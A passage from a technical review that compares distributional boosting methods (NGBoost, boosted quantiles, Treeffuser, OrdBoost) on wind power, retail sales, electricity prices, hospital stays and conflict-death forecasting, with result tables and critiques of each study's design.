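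| Training time, seconds | not reported | 15.6 | 49.6 | 119 |

The quantile model's CRPS was 5% lower than NGBoost's, a difference of about 0.75 megawatts for an average farm of 250 megawatts. It was lower on all nine farms, but the farms are close together and shared the same weather inputs, so their results are closer to one test than to nine independent ones.

The largest relative gap was in weak wind, where NGBoost's CRPS was twice the quantile model's. Output in weak wind is usually zero and occasionally higher, and NGBoost's symmetric normal distribution can't match that skew. Bruninx and colleagues show a day on which NGBoost's intervals include negative output. Judging from the overall scores, weak wind made up only about a tenth of the hours, so it accounts for roughly a fifth of the total gap.

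Forecasters can correct negative quantiles by raising them to zero. This brings each one closer to every possible outcome, so its pinball loss always falls. If a normal forecast is centred on zero and the farm produces nothing, the correction halves the CRPS, from 0.23 to 0.12 standard deviations. Bruninx and colleagues apparently did not apply it.

In strong wind, output piles up near capacity, so a normal distribution again has the wrong shape. But the Gaussian process, which also assumes a normal distribution, scored 6.2 there, close to the quantile model's 6.1 and better than NGBoost's 6.5. The normal assumption therefore cannot explain all of NGBoost's shortfall.

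Two design choices limit what we can conclude about the two approaches from the 5% gap. Bruninx and colleagues tried only one parametric family, and they suggest trying a beta distribution or a mixture of normals next. A beta distribution would keep output between zero and capacity, but it would need a separate probability for hours with no output, as in the zero-adjusted gamma. They also recalibrated only the quantile model, although they could have used held-out data to correct NGBoost's quantiles too.

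NGBoost trained three times as fast as the quantile model, close to the speedup expected from growing trees for two parameters instead of seven quantiles. It also predicted six times as fast, taking 9.5 microseconds per forecast compared with 61.2. Treeffuser took 0.3 seconds per forecast, but it would still need only about a minute to forecast the next day's 24 hours for all nine farms.

The choice of inputs affected accuracy more than the choice of method. Combining the five weather forecasts lowered Treeffuser's mean absolute error by an average of 17% compared with using one, while replacing NGBoost with Treeffuser lowered the error by 6%.

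### How Treeffuser works

*Treeffuser* (Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues, 2024) applies diffusion, the method behind many image generators, to tabular data. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to real examples, then creates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it. In Treeffuser, each example is the single number to forecast, and boosted trees learn to remove the noise.

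Training takes three steps.

1. The algorithm makes several copies of each training row, 30 by default.
2. For each copy, it draws a noise level σ and a standard normal number ζ, and replaces the outcome y with the noisy value y + σζ.
3. It trains LightGBM with squared error to predict −ζ from the noisy value, the noise level and the row's usual inputs.

Suppose tomorrow's demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the noise level is also 20. If the noisy value is 140, it exceeds the mean by 40, of which on average 20 comes from the noise and 20 from demand. The best prediction of ζ is therefore 20/20 = 1, so the trees should predict −1.

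Dividing the prediction by σ gives −0.05, which is the slope of the logarithm of the noisy value's density at 140. Statisticians call this slope the score function, which is unrelated to scoring rules. Knowing the score function at every noise level is enough to reconstruct the distribution of demand, whatever its shape. Squared error yields only a mean, but the mean of the noise determines the score function.

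To draw one possible outcome, the algorithm starts from a random number at the highest noise level and moves to the lowest in about 50 steps. Each step shifts the number in the direction given by the trees and adds a little noise. The forecaster repeats this to draw as many samples as needed and computes quantiles from them.

Treeffuser can represent distributions that are skewed or have several peaks, but it gives no formula for the density, and each sample requires about 50 predictions. Even with a perfect model, drawing a finite number of samples raises the expected CRPS by a fraction equal to one divided by that number, or about 2% for 50 samples. Bruninx and colleagues used 50 samples, so Treeffuser's lead over the quantile model would probably have been larger with more.

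With default settings on the Belgian data, Treeffuser's CRPS was 1.8% of capacity on the training data and 6.0% on the test data, no better than NGBoost's. This contradicts the report by Beltran-Velez and colleagues that Treeffuser works well without tuning. One possible reason is that the default early stopping used a random sample of hours. Output in neighbouring hours is very similar, so such a sample would not have revealed the overfitting.

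### Public datasets

Beltran-Velez and colleagues compared Treeffuser with NGBoost, quantile boosting and other methods on ten public datasets, using 25 rounds of tuning for each method and ten-fold cross-validation. Their quantile model is a single LightGBM model that takes the quantile level as an extra input and is trained on rows paired with random levels.

NGBoost and the quantile model both produced results on seven datasets. The next table also includes IBUG with a normal distribution. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed probabilities, in percentage points.

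| Dataset | CRPS, NGBoost normal | CRPS, IBUG normal | CRPS, quantiles | CRPS, Treeffuser | Calibration error, NGBoost | Calibration error, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 71.5 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Kin8nm | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Naval | 0.00044 | 0.00032 | 0.00169 | 0.00020 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Power | 2.01 | 1.61 | 5.40 | 1.49 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
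| Superconductors | 5.24 | 4.14 | 3.79 | 3.52 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Wine | 0.382 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Yacht | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.353 | 0.311 | 9.0 | 8.3 |

The quantile model had a lower CRPS than NGBoost on five of the seven datasets, though the difference on the yacht dataset was well within the variation between folds. Treeffuser beat both methods on all seven. NGBoost was better calibrated than the quantile model on five datasets, including three where its forecasts were less sharp and its CRPS was higher.

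NGBoost's poor result on the bike data seems to come from trees that were too small, and probably has little to do with its assumption of a normal distribution. IBUG also assumed a normal distribution, and its CRPS was almost the same as the quantile model's. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned only the number of trees and the learning rate for NGBoost, while the quantile model could also grow trees with up to 100 leaves. NGBoost's mean predictions had more than twice the typical error of the quantile model's.

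The quantile model seems to have had training problems of its own. Its typical error for the mean was 10 times NGBoost's on the power data and 17 times on the naval data. The difference between a normal and a flexible distribution would not cause errors that large.

On two other datasets, movies and news, NGBoost with a normal distribution failed to run. The news data are the same article shares that Friedman's logistic family fitted badly until he transformed the outcome.

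### When the normal family is correct

In a second test, Beltran-Velez and colleagues simulated outcomes from a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise of constant variance, so NGBoost's assumed distribution family was correct. The table averages their results for 5, 10 and 20 inputs.

| Training rows | CRPS, NGBoost | CRPS, quantiles | CRPS, Treeffuser | NGBoost's advantage over quantiles |
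|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.457 | 0.523 | 0.446 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.405 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.382 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.364 | −1% |

The advantage of assuming the correct distribution family shrank steadily as the data grew, which is consistent with the standard-error calculations for simple cases. The CRPS understates this advantage because it gives little weight to the tails.

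Treeffuser was slightly better than NGBoost in all four rows, even though it was not given the distribution's family. A group of neural networks that also assumed a normal distribution beat every tree-based method in all 16 combinations of sample size and number of inputs. Trees approximate a straight line with steps, so much of their error probably came from estimating the mean rather than the shape of the distribution.

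The published setup cannot be quite right, because with the stated noise variance of 1, even a perfect forecast would have an average CRPS of 0.56, higher than every score in the table. Beltran-Velez and colleagues must have rescaled the outcomes or used less noise, so the scores are useful for ranking the methods but not for judging how close any of them came to the best possible forecast.

### Retail sales

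The same paper includes a test close to the shop's problem, using daily sales from ten Walmart stores, the data behind the M5 competition. Beltran-Velez and colleagues chose 1,000 products at random, trained on about 112,000 rows from the first 1,862 days, and tested on 10,000 rows from the last 30 days. They gave NGBoost a Poisson distribution because many products sell nothing on most days and occasionally sell a lot.

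| | NGBoost, Poisson | Quantiles | Treeffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, units sold | 0.686 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Root mean squared error | 2.33 | 2.88 | 2.09 |

NGBoost's CRPS was 4% lower than the quantile model's, and Treeffuser's was 6% lower than NGBoost's. NGBoost used a Poisson distribution, which is restrictive for sales with many zeros and occasional spikes. Treeffuser best matched the observed number of zero-sales days, although it treats sales as continuous. NGBoost performed about as well as Treeffuser in the upper tail. The study did not include a negative binomial or zero-inflated distribution, which would have been a stronger parametric baseline.

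Beltran-Velez and colleagues also converted the forecasts into stock orders. If a unit costs c and sells for p, adding one unit to the current order q costs c and earns p with probability 1 − F(q), so the most profitable order is the quantile at level (p − c)/p. Over the 30 days, Treeffuser earned about as much as NGBoost and much more than the quantile model.

That test provides limited information about risk. The study assumed a margin of 50%, and if that means half the selling price, the best order is the median, so the profits depend only on the middle of each forecast. The 95% quantile, which the shop used in its plan to stock 133 units, would be the best order only if a unit cost 5% of its selling price.

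### Forecasting competitions

Boosted trees have generally done well in forecasting competitions, including the M5 uncertainty track in 2020, whose winner used LightGBM quantile models. Bruninx and colleagues cite wind power contests, including the 2024 hybrid renewable energy forecasting and trading competition, as their reason for choosing boosted trees.

These results are better evidence for boosted trees than for fitting either a distribution's parameters or quantiles. Competitors choose their own inputs, tuning and combinations of models, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of assuming a distribution. A contest that requires a fixed list of quantiles also suits quantile boosting.

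### Electricity imbalance prices

Electricity companies in Great Britain that produce or use more or less than they contracted for settle the difference at the imbalance price. This price behaves differently depending on whether the whole system has too much electricity or too little. In *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*, Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026) forecast the gap between this price and the day-ahead price for every half-hour of 2023. They used data from 2020 onward and retrained the models each month.

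The forecast was a mixture of two normal distributions, one for half-hours with a surplus and one for half-hours with a shortage. A separate NGBoost model for each regime learned the mean and standard deviation from that regime's half-hours. A logistic regression estimated the probability of each regime, and these probabilities became the mixture weights. This avoids the difficulty of separating the components during training, because the historical data record which regime applied.

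The competitor was a set of 19 linear quantile regressions, one per quantile level, with a penalty that removed unhelpful inputs. Both methods used the prices of recent trades. The table shows how much each method reduced the average pinball loss compared with linear quantile regression without the trade data.

| Method | Trade data | 15.5 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
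| NGBoost mixture | yes | 20.2% | 16.6% | 9.6% |
| Linear quantiles | yes | 20.4% | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| NGBoost mixture | no | 18.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Single normal, constant spread | yes | 2.2% | −3.4% | −11.9% |
| Same mean, past errors | yes | 17.1% | 12.3% | 1.8% |

The NGBoost mixture and the linear quantile regressions performed almost equally well at the two shorter lead times. One hour ahead, the mixture's pinball loss was 3% lower, but it was slightly less well calibrated. The mixture needed three models instead of 19, and the quantile models took 5 to 10 times as long to train and tune.

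Because the quantile models were linear, this result doesn't show that a mixture beats boosted quantiles. Without trade data, the mixture did far better than linear quantile regression with the same inputs, but that advantage may come largely from the trees' ability to learn nonlinear effects and interactions, which boosted quantile models would share.

The last two rows isolate the effect of assuming normal errors. Both methods used the same forecast of the mean, and each applied a single error distribution to every half-hour. One assumed normal errors, and the other used quantiles of the actual errors from the training period. The normal version was worse at all three lead times, and at lead times beyond 15.5 minutes it was also worse than having no trade data.

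A few extreme prices probably caused this. The training data include the volatile markets of late 2021 and 2022, and large errors inflate a fitted standard deviation, as the bulk orders did in the earlier demand example. Stylpnopoulos and colleagues also found that the constant-spread normal models gave relatively wide intervals.

### Days out of hospital

Roesler, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression*, tested a normal distribution on an outcome poorly suited to it. They predicted how many of the 90 days after surgery a patient would spend alive and out of hospital. The day of surgery counts as a hospital day, so the outcome runs from 0 to 89.

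The models were trained on 2.24 million adults who had surgery in New Zealand's public hospitals between 2010 and 2022, and tested on 168,750 who had surgery in 2024. The 11 inputs included age, the type of operation and its severity. In the test data, 21.3% of patients had the maximum of 89 days, 1,698 had zero days and only 34 had one.

Their own method, OrdBoost, fixes 11 outcomes, such as 30, 60 and 85 days, and trains a boosted classifier for each to estimate the probability that the patient's result is at or below it. This reverses quantile boosting, which fixes a probability and learns the corresponding outcome. Together the classifiers give 11 points on the distribution function without assuming a distribution family.

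Like separately trained quantiles, the classifiers can give inconsistent predictions. If one gives a 30% chance of at most 60 days and the next gives a 28% chance of at most 70, OrdBoost replaces both with their average, 29%. OrdBoost fills in the distribution between the 11 points using the pattern of outcomes in the training data.

| | Same forecast for every patient | NGBoost, normal | OrdBoost |
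|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, days | 4.2 | 3.86 | 2.95 |
| Mean absolute error, days | 5.0 | 5.06 | 3.86 |

OrdBoost's CRPS was 24% lower than NGBoost's. NGBoost's median forecasts were no more accurate than predicting the overall median for every patient. Its intervals were much too wide in the middle of the distribution, where the nominal 60% interval contained 90% of outcomes. Roesler and colleagues limited NGBoost's forecasts to between 0 and 89, but that does not recreate the spike at zero. NGBoost never predicted a median below 14 days.

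OrdBoost was not perfectly calibrated either. It tended to predict too few days out of hospital, and its 95% intervals covered 97% of outcomes. Those intervals were 26 days wide on average, compared with 22 for NGBoost, so OrdBoost was sharper only at lower coverage levels.

The choice of distribution family probably explains only part of the CRPS gap. NGBoost had a learning rate of 0.1 and otherwise default settings, while OrdBoost's classifiers could grow trees with up to 512 leaves. An ordinary boosted model trained on absolute error with equally large trees had a mean absolute error of 3.92 days, almost as low as OrdBoost's. NGBoost might have predicted the centre better with larger trees, but no normal distribution could represent the two spikes.

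### Deaths in armed conflict

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) forecasts monthly deaths from state-based armed conflict across Africa and the Middle East on a grid of 13,110 half-degree cells. In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the cells had any deaths.

They use two models. A classifier estimates the probability of at least one death, and a second model, trained only on cells and months with deaths, predicts how many. The forecast is a set of 1,000 draws. If the classifier gives a 3% chance of deaths, about 30 draws come from the second model and the rest are zeros. A zero-adjusted family has the same structure, but here each step has its own model, tuned separately.

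For the second step, Mittermaier and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among NGBoost with a log-normal distribution, a quantile regression forest and a distributional random forest, which splits the data to separate whole distributions. They trained a separate model for each of 12 forecast horizons, from 3 to 14 months ahead, and compared one set of models for the whole area with sets for six smaller regions. They selected NGBoost for 75% of the whole-area models and 80% of the regional ones.

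A log-normal distribution suits death counts above zero because they are very skewed. The second step also had little data, which favours a method that assumes a distribution family. The tuning data contained 4.4 million rows, but fewer than about 17,500 recorded any deaths, and some regions had little more than 1,000. Mittermaier and colleagues do not report how much better NGBoost scored than the two forests, and they did not include quantile boosting among the candidates.

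Their combined forecasts beat most of the simple benchmarks. In each of six test years, the whole-area model's CRPS was 1% to 12% lower than that of a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. The gains were smallest in 2021 and 2022, when the CRPS was about five to ten times as high as in the other years. The average CRPS in a year depends almost entirely on the number of deaths, so a few very violent months can hide improvements elsewhere. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which ran the forecasting challenge, ranked the models first at this level of detail on later data that were unavailable at the time of the forecasts.

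### Results by type of data

The next table lists the comparisons. Margins are in CRPS, except for imbalance prices, where they are in average pinball loss. None of the five studies included a pretrained forecasting model (a neural network trained in advance on many other time series), so they do not show how boosted trees compare with one.

| Data | Family assumed by NGBoost | Method without a family | Better score | Margin |
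|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power, all hours | normal | conformalized boosted quantiles | quantiles | 5% |
| Wind power, weak wind | normal | conformalized boosted quantiles | quantiles | 50% |
| Seven public datasets | normal | boosted quantiles | quantiles on five, NGBoost on two | 4% to 74% |
| Simulated normal data, 100 rows | normal (correct) | boosted quantiles | NGBoost | 13% |
| Simulated normal data, 5,000 rows | normal (correct) | boosted quantiles | quantiles | 1% |
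| Daily retail sales | Poisson | boosted quantiles | NGBoost | 4% |
| Imbalance prices, 15.5 minutes ahead | mixture of two normals | linear quantiles | practically equal | under 1% |
| Imbalance prices, 60 minutes ahead | mixture of two normals | linear quantiles | NGBoost | 3% |
| Days out of hospital | normal | boosted classifiers | classifiers | 24% |
| Conflict deaths, where any occurred | log-normal | two kinds of random forest | NGBoost, in 75% to 80% of models | not reported |
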